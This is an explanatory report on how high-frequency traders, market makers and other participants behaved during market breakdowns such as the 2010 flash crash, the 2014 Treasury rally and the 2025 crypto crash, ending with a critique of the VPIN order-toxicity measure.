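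The Market Makers' behaviour changed sharply during the crash. In ordinary trading, they bought about 15 contracts during the same second that the price dropped a tick, then sold them over about the next ten seconds. During the crash, they bought almost nothing in that first second, sold about 11 contracts in the next, and bought later. A joint test of all the adjustments rejects the hypothesis that their trading pattern stayed the same.

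The HFTs' same-second response barely changed during the fall. Only one of the 24 adjustments for that period was statistically significant at the usual level, about as many as chance would produce, and the joint test showed no reliable change either. Their response did reverse in the recovery, when they began to sell into rising prices as a textbook market maker does.

The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the margin of error on the HFTs' same-second figure is about 14 contracts either way, so their true response could have been anything from about 19 to 47 contracts. That range rules out that they stopped trading or reversed their behaviour, but their response could have weakened by a third without being detected. The equation also explains only about 2% of the variation in the HFTs' second-by-second trading, so their trading could have changed a good deal in ways the equation doesn't measure.

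### Staying in the market without holding it up

On quiet days, high-frequency traders sold as the price dropped rather than cushioning the fall, and they did the same in the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues think that much of this was quote sniping, in which a fast trader trades against a quote that a slower trader hasn't had time to update. Suppose slow traders are still bidding 1,100.00 when the price is about to drop. A fast trader sells to the last of them, posts its own bid at 1,099.75 and buys the contracts back there, gaining $12.50 per contract. On 3 to 5 May the HFTs accounted for 34% of all selling that accepted someone else's bid. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell, then fell to 15% in the first 100 contracts at the new price. The pattern was weaker on 6 May, when the shares were 26%, 39% and 15%.

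High-frequency traders were a source of toxic order flow for slower traders. They could profit from a fall by staying active, which gave them a reason to stay that an ordinary market maker doesn't have. Their staying helped the market very little, because they were mostly trading with one another. The regulators' final report found that in a 14-second stretch just before the trading pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

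The HFTs and Market Makers were also willing to hold only small inventories. The HFTs' combined inventory never passed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never passed 1,500. While prices were falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Even if both groups had built up their largest inventories and kept them, they would have absorbed less than a fifth of the difference.

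Shortly before the pause, the HFTs, the sixteen fastest accounts, aggressively sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier. They were now competing with other sellers for buyers, and the price fell significantly further as they sold. The Market Makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

This looks more like a market full of traders at their risk limits than one that the capable traders had abandoned. Both groups bought as the price fell, stopped adding to their positions at about the levels they had reached on calmer days, and kept trading. Kirilenko and colleagues compare this with a theoretical model by Weill, in which intermediaries foresee that a wave of selling will end, buy nothing during the initial drop and accumulate contracts only as the price recovers. That would have been close to the conjecture that capable agents withdraw under stress, but the actual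 traders bought during the initial drop.

### What the futures market does to the four claims

Claim (a), that agents withdraw under stress, holds for the market as a whole. Bids disappeared, and according to the preliminary report, the spread widened at about 2:45 and "certain active traders partially withdrew". But this doesn't show that the HFTs withdrew. Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades. If an HFT usually kept bids for 500 contracts in the order book and cut them to 20, their data wouldn't show the cancellations, and the trades that still went through might follow the same pattern as before. Their result therefore can't show whether HFTs withdrew their offers, which the conjecture is about at least as much as trading.

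Records of unfilled orders exist, and another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) used them to analyse the whole order book to the thousandth of a second. Such records can show exactly when bids disappeared, but not whose they were, because the exchange doesn't publish the account behind each order. *Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) had E-mini order records labelled by account, but used them to study how HFTs anticipate price moves. Order records for 6 May labelled in the same way would come close to establishing who left and who stayed.

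The evidence is against claim (b), that withdrawal rises with capability, at least where capability means speed. The faster group kept its pattern during the fall and the slower group didn't, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Activity is only a proxy for speed, but it seems to be a good one here, because Clark-Joseph later confirmed that accounts chosen by activity send orders within thousandths of a second.

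The result is weaker for forecasting. The HFTs as a group had some skill at short-range forecasting. On the three ordinary days, the price was 17% of a tick higher one second after they had bought, and most of that gain was still there twenty seconds later. But the group may have been very mixed. Clark-Joseph identified 30 HFTs in the E-mini and found that only eight made money overall on orders that accepted other traders' offers. Kirilenko and colleagues' regression adds the sixteen accounts together, so two or three excellent forecasters could have left while the rest carried on, and the total might have barely changed. Nobody has ranked the accounts by their ability to detect danger, so we can't tell from the futures data whether the accounts best at it left or stayed.

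Claim (c), that the agents who remain are crude or misaligned, fits one important seller, the selling program that stayed to the end, but little else. The HFTs also stayed to the end. Most of what long-term sellers sold beyond what long-term buyers bought went to accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders, a broad group that includes arbitrageurs. Their share of volume rose from 31% to 40%. Many could probably take on large positions because they were selling shares at the same time, which takes some sophistication. American prosecutors later accused a trader of placing deceptive orders in this market on the same day, but that case concerns a person carrying out a plan rather than an agent left behind when others withdrew.

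The selling program also provides the best test of claim (d), that the agents who remain determine the outcome, and it seems to support the claim fairly well for the thirteen minutes of the fall. In that time the program sold about 35,000 contracts, close to the 33,944 by which long-term sellers' sales exceeded long-term buyers' purchases. Without the program, the two sides would have been nearly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way.

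But the program kept selling after the price turned, until about 2:51. It therefore sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts in roughly six minutes, far faster than before, while the price was rising. The program was as crude as before, but other traders were now willing to buy. A crude seller could set the direction of this market only while nobody with money was willing to buy.

### Why firms stopped bidding for shares

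The stock market is much closer to what the conjecture describes. Regulators interviewed large trading firms after the crash and reported in their final findings that many had set their automated systems to pause trading if prices moved beyond a preset limit. The plunge in futures and index funds triggered those pauses at many firms at about the same time, and people then had to decide whether it was safe to start again.

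Some of the firms that withdrew suspected that the prices on their screens came from faulty data. Others were close to their limits on losses or positions, or doubted that their systems could handle the volume of orders. Prices were falling in so many securities at once that a number of firms feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. The firms couldn't measure the danger they had detected.

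Firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, which could make even a trader who knew exactly what a share was worth lose money. Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40. A firm buys 1,000 shares at $15, sells them at $25 as the price recovers, and appears to have made $10,000. That evening the exchanges cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level, which for this share includes any trade at $16 or less. The firm's purchase is cancelled, but its sale stands. It now owes 1,000 shares, and if it buys them at $40 it loses $15,000. The exchanges did choose a 60% threshold, but only after the market closed, so nobody could plan around it during the crash.

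In principle, careful traders can profit by coming back to buy when a price falls. In the flash crash, that profit was least certain where prices had fallen furthest, because the exchanges were most likely to cancel those trades. Better forecasts of a share's value would not have removed this uncertainty.

Some market makers quoted wider spreads, others offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some switched to trading by hand but could follow only a few securities that way. Firms that normally fill retail customers' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead, which added sell orders to the order books just as buyers were leaving.

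### A cent a share

A market order to sell accepts the best available bid, however low. Once the real bids for a share were gone, the best one left could be a stub quote, a placeholder price not meant to be traded on, so some shares sold for one cent. Some buyers paid $100,000 a share because their orders met stub quotes to sell. Regulators later banned stub quotes.

Many of the sell orders came from retail investors' stop-loss instructions. An investor who owns a share at $40 may tell a broker to sell if it falls to $36, expecting to get about that much. Once the share touches $36, the instruction becomes a market order, and if the next bid is a cent, the investor gets a cent. The sale can also lower the price enough to trigger another investor's instruction. Claim (c) therefore has much stronger support for shares than for futures. In the most extreme trades, an automatic order to sell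 at any price was matched with a placeholder bid that nobody had meant as a real offer, and neither side had judged a cent to be a sensible price.

However, in the CFTC and SEC staff's early analysis of cancelled trades, short sales, in which the seller doesn't yet own the shares, made up about 70% of the sales to stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. An ordinary investor's stop-loss order isn't a short sale, but a firm handling one may sell short on an exchange and then buy the customer's shares. These sales could therefore still have begun with retail customers, though we can't tell how many did from the short-sale label alone.

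Some of the loss of bids may not have been due to firms choosing to leave. The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, and this may have sent orders to other exchanges with fewer bids. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca because it had been slow to respond. NYSE Arca is the main listing exchange for nearly all exchange-traded funds, which made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. The staff treat both explanations as hypotheses in the preliminary report. If these explanations are right, some orders reached a stub quote on one exchange while better bids were available on another.

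Claim (d) holds in the stock market for a small group of securities and a short time. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. In the worst-hit ones, crude orders set the price for some minutes, until firms had checked their data and come back. By about 3:00 most securities were again trading at normal prices. The exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades, so in many cases the crude agents determined the price on the screen but not who finally owned the shares. The exchanges did not cancel trades at 30% or 50% below the earlier price, so investors whose stop-loss orders went through at those prices were left with the losses.

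The stock-market evidence on claim (b) is thin. Professional firms with advanced systems left and simple retail orders stayed, as the claim predicts, but the fastest professionals did not all behave alike. HFTs as a group traded more as volume rose and were net sellers in the falling market. When individual shares began to collapse, some carried on while others cut back or stopped. The final findings don't rank these firms by speed or skill, and no published study follows individual accounts across the whole stock market as Kirilenko and colleagues did for futures. The firms also supplied their own reasons for leaving, and they had an interest in presenting their exit to regulators as prudent.

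Even the contrast between professionals and retail investors may have little to do with capability. A firm's automatic pause, which stops it from buying, and an investor's stop-loss order, which sells the investor's shares, are both fixed rules triggered by a falling price. A trading firm with mediocre forecasts and a tight pause limit would have left the market before one with excellent forecasts and a loose limit.

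## Did the fastest traders leave in other market breakdowns?

In later breakdowns with good records, fast traders usually kept trading but offered less liquidity. When many stocks fell at once, though, they tended to switch from buying to selling, and slower traders bought what they sold.

### Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within twelve minutes, with no news to explain it. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which falls when the note's price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points between 9:33 and 9:39 and had regained most of that by 9:45. Five official bodies investigated and published their findings in the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Their staff had order-book records that identified the firms taking part, unlike the public evidence on the 2010 futures crash.

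The two biggest groups in this market are principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer, and bank dealers, which also serve customers and do more of their trading by hand. Principal trading firms are faster on the whole, but the staff point out that some bank dealers trade much like them, and that many of the smaller principal trading firms aren't fast.

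| Ten-year note, bond trading platforms | Principal trading firms | Bank dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading while the price rose | 73.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of trading while the price fell back | 62.3% | 33.6% |
| Share of orders near the best price, price rising | about 80% | under 15% |
| Share of orders near the best price, price falling back | about 65% | about 30% |

Total trading ran at six to ten times its normal level, so both groups traded more than usual. But both offered less for others to trade against. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the orders waiting in the book for the ten-year note were about 20% of the year's average for that time of day.

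The principal trading firms accounted for most of this loss. They cut the size of their orders but kept their bids and asks close together. In the futures market, the average spread that day was 1.2 ticks, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. The bank dealers widened their spreads a great deal and for short periods had few or no offers to sell on the bond platforms.

Which group withdrew more depends on whether one counts missing orders or compares each group with its usual number. Suppose principal trading firms normally post 70 of every 100 orders and everyone else posts 30. If only 20 orders remain and principal trading firms hold 80% of them, those firms have 16 left and the others have 4. Of the 80 missing orders, principal trading firms removed 54, which is 77% of their usual number, and the others removed 26, which is 87% of theirs. The starting split is invented, but it shows how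 the fastest group can cause most of a shortage and still withdraw proportionally less than slower firms.

The narrow spread also helped large trades less than usual. Small trades could be made almost normally, but many of the orders that would usually fill a large trade were missing. Someone who wanted to trade $100 million of the ten-year note, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best one.

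The trading shares also need to be corrected for self-trading. While the price was rising, the same firm was on both sides of 14.9% of the trading in the ten-year note. This happens mostly at principal trading firms, because they run several programs at once and one can trade with another. If all of this self-trading was theirs, removing it would lower their share from 73.5% to about 69%, still far above the bank dealers' share.

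Some of the principal trading firms' programs posted offers to sell, which kept the price from jumping over gaps, while others bought aggressively as the price rose. The staff found that most of this buying added to positions the programs already held, so it wasn't just market makers covering what they had sold. The two kinds of trading nearly cancelled out, so the group's total position barely changed.

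At around 9:34 that morning, messages to the futures exchange peaked at about 40 per millisecond, and the exchange took longer to process each order. A fast trader can risk posting large orders because it can cancel them quickly. If cancelling slows down, it makes sense for the trader to post smaller orders, even if its forecasts are as good as before. The staff say that some firms monitor these delays and adjust to them, but they don't establish that this is why order sizes fell.

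This is evidence against claim (b), that withdrawal rises with capability, where capability means speed. The faster group stayed closer to the market price, and its share of trading rose. The main gap is that the records don't cover trades between dealers and their own customers, which make up a large part of the bond market. A bank that removed its offers from the platforms may still have been selling to clients by phone.

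### Shares and funds, 24 August 2015

US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after markets had fallen in the US and abroad. Within fifteen minutes of the open, over a fifth of the shares in the S&P 500 and over two fifths of those in the Nasdaq-100 had at some point been down 10% or more from the previous day's close, according to the SEC staff research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

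Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like those of a company, were among the worst affected. Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, said that some had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, and that the rapid fall had triggered automatic trading pauses in a number of securities, many of them ETFs (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

A discount like this could mean that careful traders left, but trading pauses could also have contributed to it. If a fund owns shares worth $100 and sells for $80, a trader can normally buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference. But if trading in some of those shares has paused, the trader can't sell them and may not know what they are worth. A better forecaster would have the same difficulty. The pauses also stop everyone from trading a security, whatever their ability, so some of the missing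 buyers may not have chosen to leave.

Neither the SEC staff note on August 24 nor a later study that the SEC (2017) commissioned can count for or against claim (b), because neither identifies whose orders went missing. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, describes the note's conclusions as purely factual, with little or no conjecture. Katten, a law firm, lists among the note's subjects the exchanges' lack of a uniform approach and the way volatility affects exchange-traded products. The later study used measures of market quality to trace how the shock and the pauses affected linked options and futures.

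### Crypto, 10 October 2025

Late on 10 October 2025, a fall in cryptocurrency prices set off forced selling that closed at least 1.6 million accounts. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's newsletter, puts the value destroyed at about $19.3 billion. Figures for forced sales usually count full positions, including the borrowed part, so the owners' own losses were probably smaller. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) reports that the market value of all cryptocurrencies fell by more than $500 billion.

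In a forced sale, an exchange sells a trader's position to protect the loan that helped buy it. For example, a trader puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 8%, the position is worth $92 and only $2 of the trader's money is left. The exchange then sells the whole position, often before the trader can react. The sale pushes the price down a little further, which brings the next borrower to the point of a forced sale.

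The exchange's selling program is a crude agent, like the fund manager's program in 2010, so claim (c), that the agents who remain are crude or misaligned, has good support here on the selling side. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* reports that between 8 and 10 October, total outstanding leveraged positions fell by 15% in bitcoin, 24% in ether and more than 25% in other coins.

Estimates of how much buying interest disappeared differ widely. Amberdata, a data company, says orders in the book fell 46% within hours, from $48 million to $26 million, and then recovered to just over $30 million. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* says that bitcoin orders at the best prices fell by more than 90% on key exchanges, and that spreads widened from under 0.1% to more than 10% at the extremes.

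Both figures could be right if Amberdata counted orders over a wider range of prices. A market maker that moves a $1 million bid from the best price to 1% below it reduces the amount bid at the best price by $1 million, but leaves the total within 2% unchanged. It has withdrawn only in the sense that it now offers a worse price. FTI Consulting says many market makers did widen their spreads, while Kaiko says they stepped back.

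More fundamentally, these figures don't show who left, because an order disappears from the book both when a market maker cancels it and when a forced sale fills it. A market maker whose order is filled this way hasn't left, and has just bought from someone who had to sell. Amberdata attributes the fall in orders to market makers pulling their quotes and calls them "momentum amplifiers during stress". That is plausible, but a falling total of anonymous orders can't establish it or show whether the more capable market makers left first.

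Some traders may have been unable to act. FTI Consulting reports that frozen exchange interfaces kept some from managing their risk or moving money between exchanges. Exchanges also used automatic deleveraging, in which an exchange that can't find buyers for losing positions closes some winning ones instead. A market maker that owns bitcoin in one place and hedges by betting against it in another could have that bet closed without warning. However good its forecasts, it would then have to sell its bitcoin or accept the risk of the price falling.

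The main cause is still disputed. SKrypto's candidates include a deliberate attack, a systemic failure, too much borrowing and a lack of regulation of market makers. Kaiko also points to pricing problems at the exchange Binance and in USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Until someone publishes records that identify the traders, the event supports claim (a), that agents withdraw under stress, only for the market as a whole, and it leaves claim (b) untested.

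### One stock or many at once

Large crashes are rare and each is different, so several researchers have studied many smaller ones. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) examined 45,200 sudden price moves in 40 large American stocks in 2008 and 2009. They divided the trading day into ten-second intervals, removed the part of each price change that a simple market model could predict, and kept the most extreme 0.1%. The average move was 0.478%, about 17 times the size of an ordinary ten-second change. Nasdaq supplied the data and had labelled 26 firms as high-frequency traders.

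Sokolov's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, includes the paper and gives the full figures. In an average move, the HFTs took offers for 2,296 shares in the direction of the price and supplied 2,539 shares against it, so on balance they traded 243 shares against the move.

That average combines two opposite results. When one stock moved alone, the HFTs traded against the move by 1,296 shares. When two or more stocks moved in the same ten seconds (57% of the sample), the HFTs traded with the move by 549 shares per stock. They were neutral when exactly two stocks moved and traded with the move when three or more did.

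The HFTs stayed when the price of a single share moved sharply. They supplied 546 shares on balance in the largest quarter of the moves, compared with 116 in the smallest. They could still withdraw when many shares fell at once, even if the falls were milder.

Brogaard and colleagues think the reason is risk limits. An HFT that buys a falling share can tolerate the risk if its other positions are stable, but if ten shares are falling, it may be building up ten losing positions at once. They estimated how much the HFTs as a group could lose in the next ten seconds if prices moved against them. The estimate was $287 in ordinary intervals, $936 when one stock was making an extreme move and over $5,000 when more than ten were. These sums are small for 26 firms because they cover only ten seconds and one exchange, so the increase is more informative than the level.

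Capability is a poor explanation for this difference, because the same firms steadied prices in one setting and pushed them further in the other without becoming faster or better at forecasting in between. Their ordinary trading also complicates the idea that they withdrew. High-frequency traders usually trade in the direction of the price change. For a price change of a given size, they did so less during extreme moves than at other times, even when the extreme moves involved several stocks.

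About two thirds of the moves took place from September to November 2008, so the study mostly covers the worst months of one financial crisis. Like the 2010 futures study, it combines the data for all the HFTs, so it can't show whether a few of them left.

In milder conditions, sharp moves can attract liquidity. Another essay in Sokolov's thesis examines short price runs in large Toronto stocks. In the largest tenth of these runs, prices moved by an average of 0.13%. Traders had orders for an average of 2,034 shares at the best price on the side the market was moving towards, compared with 1,238 in smaller runs. Whoever placed the extra orders presumably expected the price to turn, but the data don't identify them.

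Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) found a different result for shorter events. They studied crashes lasting a second and a half in 74 Nasdaq stocks of all sizes from 2008 to 2010. HFTs made extreme moves on this timescale significantly worse, while the other traders helped support prices.

The disagreement remains unexplained, though the length of the window may account for part of it. An HFT that sells 1,000 shares in the first second and buys 1,200 over the next nine is a net buyer over ten seconds, although it sold when the price was falling fastest. But Brogaard and colleagues also checked the price moves second by second and found no such reversal on average. Desagre and colleagues call the HFTs' behaviour in these crashes ambiguous.

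### Fast market makers with a contract

*Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* gives the best real-market support for the conjecture. It covers 37 large French stocks traded in Paris in 2013 and identifies 148 periods when a price kept falling much faster than its normal volatility would suggest. The falls averaged 1.35% and lasted nine and a half minutes on average.

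Designated market makers agree with the exchange to post both bids and asks in return for lower fees. In this market all of them were HFTs, either specialist trading firms or the market-making desks of investment banks.

In 121 of the falls, the trouble was confined to one or a few stocks. The banks' market makers bought throughout these falls, and the specialist firms gave weaker support. The banks' market makers lost about €2,800 per fall on average, while the exchange paid them about €25 for supplying liquidity.

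The other 27 falls were parts of two wider declines, in which the market makers switched to selling. When each fall is divided into three equal stages, the specialist firms sold in the middle stage and the banks' market makers sold in the last. Traders that the French regulator did not classify as HFTs bought in all three stages.

So when the stress was broad, the fast professionals stopped buying and the slow traders kept buying, which is what claim (b) predicts for speed. But the 27 falls count as only two events for this purpose, because fourteen took place on 17 April, the day the French government announced new austerity measures, and thirteen on 3 September, when there was no known news.

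The result also differs from the one for E-mini futures in 2010, when HFTs kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. Using the same statistical method, the Paris researchers found that designated market makers changed their trading in the wider declines but not in the isolated ones. The results may differ because the fast futures traders were already selling into falling prices on normal days, so they had less support to withdraw.

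The slow traders who stayed don't fit claim (c) well. The researchers think they were investors who judged the shares to be cheap, which would mean they were using information rather than ignoring it. Some, however, may have been too slow to cancel old bids. There is weak evidence that slow traders lost money in the wider declines, which would fit either account, because prices recovered only partly.

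Slow traders also had a large influence on whether a crash happened. In the other periods studied, which had equally heavy selling but no sharp fall, designated market makers were often selling too, but slow traders put in much more money. This supports a version of claim (d) in which the agents who remain determine the outcome, but the outcome can be good. If enough patient buyers stay, the market can avoid a crash without the fast traders.

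Not all the fast traders had turned passive, either. The selling in the wider declines began with investment banks' fast desks trading on their own account. They made an average profit of about €5,400 per fall, and the researchers conclude that the desks were trading on information, since the price stayed lower afterwards. The desks were probably among the most capable traders in the market, and they were active from the start because they expected to gain from the fall.

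Anand and Venkataraman (2016) studied voluntary market makers, who work without a contract, using 2006 Toronto Stock Exchange records that tracked individual traders anonymously. Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, summarise the main finding as being that the liquidity these market makers supplied depended on their profits, their inventory risk and market conditions, such as whether volatility was high that day.

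They also tended to cut back at the same time, according to the Paris researchers' account of the paper. This timing can matter more than how often each one leaves. If three market makers are each absent one day in ten for unrelated reasons, all three are absent together one day in a thousand, but if they all respond to the same warning, that rises to one day in ten. Market makers of equal ability can leave together in this way, so the finding supports the explanation that agents act alike at least as well as it supports claim (b).

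In Toronto, designated market makers eased the liquidity shortage when the voluntary ones withdrew together, but in Paris they didn't when the stress was broad. The Paris researchers' explanation is that the designated market makers there were also high-frequency traders, and that this affected their behavior in a broad decline more than their contracts did.

### Staying to compete with the customer

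Fast traders can stay in a one-sided market and still make it harder to trade in. A pension fund buying a large number of shares usually spreads its order over hours. A market maker that sells short to the fund must later buy the shares back. If it does so while the fund is still buying, the two compete for the same shares.

Korajczyk and Murphy studied about 1.2 million institutional trades in Canada from January 2012 to June 2013. High-frequency traders (HFTs) undid 21.6% of a moderate position within fifteen minutes when no large trade was under way, and 32.4% during a large trade. At those rates, an HFT that is short 1,000 shares buys back about 385 of them in half an hour when there is no large trade, and about 543 during one. HFTs undid their positions faster during large trades mostly by trading more in the same direction as the institution, and to a lesser extent by making fewer offers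 to it.

van Kervel and Menkveld's *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* describes a similar sequence in Swedish stocks. The HFTs first traded against the institutions' orders, which helped them, and later traded alongside them, which raised their costs.

Korajczyk and Murphy used a change in fees to test whether the HFTs were causing these costs. In April 2012 the Canadian regulator began charging traders according to how many messages they sent, which made revising orders more expensive. The HFTs sent about 20% fewer messages. Large institutional trades then moved prices about 15% less, and the trades of the institutions with the most profitable records moved them 28% less. But spreads seem to have widened, so trades below roughly $2 million became more expensive.

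Most of these trades took place in ordinary conditions, so the study isn't evidence about crashes. It does support the argument that a trader able to detect informed customers will give them worse terms, because the best-informed institutions gained the most when quick revisions became costly. But the study doesn't compare HFTs that are better at detecting informed customers with those that are worse at it, and claim (b) depends on that comparison.

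The table separates trading less from offering less or changing sides.

| Event or study | Who reduced activity | Who remained | Did exit rise with speed or sophistication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds, 2014 (U.S. Treasury) | Nobody traded less. Principal trading firms made smaller offers; bank dealers widened spreads and briefly stopped offering to sell | Both groups, with a larger share for principal trading firms | No, for speed |
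| US shares and funds, 2015 | Not identified; pauses stopped some trading | Not identified | Unknown |
| Crypto, 2025 | Probably market makers, but the order books are anonymous | Exchanges' forced-selling programs | Unknown |
| Brogaard and colleagues | HFTs stopped absorbing pressure, on balance, when three or more stocks moved | HFTs in single-stock moves; slower traders took the other side in broad ones | No in single stocks; partly, for speed, in broad moves |
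| Desagre and colleagues | HFTs added to moves lasting 1.5 seconds | Slower traders supported prices | Partly, for speed, but by changing sides |
| *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* | Fast designated market makers switched to selling in broad declines | Slow traders, as buyers | Yes, for speed, on two days; no in isolated falls |
| Anand and Venkataraman | Voluntary market makers, often together | Designated market makers | Not directly tested |
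| Korajczyk and Murphy | No general exit; HFTs competed with large orders | HFTs | No exit to compare |

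## Can a measure of toxic order flow warn that liquidity is about to vanish?

An agent can leave a market before the price collapses only if it gets some warning. The best-known candidate for such a warning is VPIN, a running measure of order imbalance per unit of volume traded. Its inventors report that it rose for hours before the 2010 flash crash, and that the toxic order flow behind it drove market makers out. Two critics recalculated VPIN and found that it had been as high about once a month before the crash, and that it mostly reflected how fast people were trading and how much prices were already moving.

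The dispute bears on claim (b), that more capable agents withdraw more, where capability means the ability to detect danger. If a formula could detect toxic flow hours ahead, the agents using it could leave before everyone else, but they would have no head start if it only repeats what any trader can see in prices and volumes.

### Calculating VPIN from prices and volume

To estimate PIN, the probability that an order comes from an informed trader, researchers fit a model of order arrivals to counts of buys and sells. This is hard to do in a market with thousands of trades a minute. Easley and colleagues designed VPIN to avoid the model fitting. The calculation has five steps:

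1. Cut trading into buckets of equal volume V, usually one-fiftieth of an average day's trading. For E-mini futures, that is about 40,000 contracts.
2. Divide each bucket into one-minute bars. For each bar, take the price change ΔP and divide it by σ, the standard deviation of such changes.
3. Count a fraction Z(ΔP/σ) of the bar's volume as buying and the rest as selling. Z is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns no change into 50%, a large rise into nearly 100% and a large fall into nearly 0%.
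4. Take the difference between buying and selling in the bucket, ignoring its sign.
5. Average this over the last n buckets, usually 50, and divide by V.

If B and S are the buying and selling in a bucket and Vᵢ is the volume in bar i, then

B = Σ Vᵢ × Z(ΔPᵢ / σ), and S = V − B

VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) / (nV)

Step 3 is called bulk volume classification because it divides up a whole block of trades at once, without identifying who started each one.

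In a simplified case with three buckets and one price change in each, the price doesn't move in the first bucket, falls by half a standard deviation in the second and by a full one in the third. The formula counts 50%, 30.9% and 15.9% of the volume as buying, so the imbalances are 0, 0.383 and 0.683 of a bucket. VPIN is their average, 0.355.

This number comes only from price changes. VPIN would still be 0.355 if buyers and sellers had actually started the same number of trades in all three buckets. It would also be 0.355 if the price had risen by the same amounts, so VPIN doesn't indicate which way the price will go.

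Easley and colleagues measure time by trading volume because they expect important news to attract more trading. On an average day, VPIN updates 50 times and covers about a day of trading. On 6 May 2010 it updated 137 times, and by 12:17 p.m. the 50 volume buckets used to calculate it covered only half a day.

Their first work on the flash crash used a cruder rule for step 3. It counted all of a minute's volume as buying if the price rose and all of it as selling if the price fell. If the price didn't change, the minute kept the previous minute's label. This tick-rule version and the bulk version give different results for the crash.

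### What its inventors say it showed

*The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) argues that order flow became more toxic in the hours and days before the collapse, and that the crash might not have happened if liquidity providers had stayed. *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) quotes the timeline from that work for VPIN, a measure of toxic order flow. VPIN was in the top 10% of its past readings by 11:55 a.m. New York time and in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30, two minutes before the fall began, it had reached the highest level in the contract's history.

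VPIN's inventors disclosed in their 2012 paper that they had applied for a patent on it and had a financial interest in it. One of them, Marcos López de Prado, was then head of high-frequency futures trading at Tudor Investment Corporation, which owned the VPIN trademark. The result may still be right, but these interests make independent recalculation more valuable.

Two later episodes support Easley and colleagues' case. On 14 March 2011, as the Fukushima nuclear crisis unfolded, VPIN for E-mini futures had reached its 97th percentile by 3 p.m. Between 6 and 11 that evening, the contract lost about 2.5% on light trading. On 5 May 2011, VPIN for crude oil futures passed its 90th percentile at 9:53 a.m., and oil lost more than 8% over the following hours. But the researchers chose these episodes knowing what had happened next, so the episodes can't show how often a high reading is a false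 alarm.

VPIN also can't show that toxic flow drove particular traders out, because it uses only prices and volumes. Kirilenko and colleagues' account-level records show that the slower Market Makers changed their trading pattern during the fall, while the fastest accounts didn't. If toxic flow changed any traders' behaviour, it was probably that of the slower group.

### Why VPIN rises when trading speeds up

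*VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2011) recalculated the tick-rule version of VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. Just before the crash, VPIN was about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of the days in the sample up to then. It reached its record high only after the crash.

The cause of that late record is partly mechanical. Suppose a bucket of 1,000 contracts takes six minutes to fill. The first 500 trade over three minutes while the price rises or holds steady, and the other 500 trade over the next three while it falls. The tick rule counts 500 as buying and 500 as selling, so the imbalance is zero. Now suppose the same trades happen six times as fast. All 1,000 contracts trade within one minute that ends with a lower price, so the rule counts them all as selling and the imbalance is 1. In Andersen and Bondarenko's version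 of this example, the same trades at two, three, four and five times the original speed give imbalances of 0.4, 0, 0.6 and 0.8.

They also calculated the average imbalance if a coin toss decided whether each minute counted as buying or selling. It would be 0.27 with eight minutes of equal volume in a bucket, 0.5 with two or three, and always 1 with only one. An ordinary bucket during regular trading hours contains eight or nine minutes. On the afternoon of the crash, buckets contained at most three from 2:10 p.m. on, and between 2:40 and 2:55 a bucket filled in less than a minute. VPIN would have risen sharply then even if buying and selling had been evenly matched.

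Andersen and Bondarenko accept that heavy trading may itself be a symptom of toxic flow. But anyone can observe trading volume directly, so VPIN is useful only if it adds information beyond volume. To test this, they built a benchmark that keeps the actual speed of trading but assigns the buy and sell labels by coin toss. They measured how much of the variation in later price movements each indicator explained. The VIX, in the last row, measures the volatility that option prices imply for the coming month.

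| Indicator | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-rule VPIN | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Benchmark with coin-toss labels | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 8.9% | 33.6% |
| Bulk VPIN | 11.1% | 39.3% |
| VIX | 21.3% | 78.4% |

The coin-toss benchmark forecast about three times as well as tick-rule VPIN, so the buy and sell labels made the forecast worse. Bulk VPIN did better, but it uses the size of recent price changes as an input, and large price changes tend to follow one another. Bulk VPIN still explained only about half as much as the VIX.

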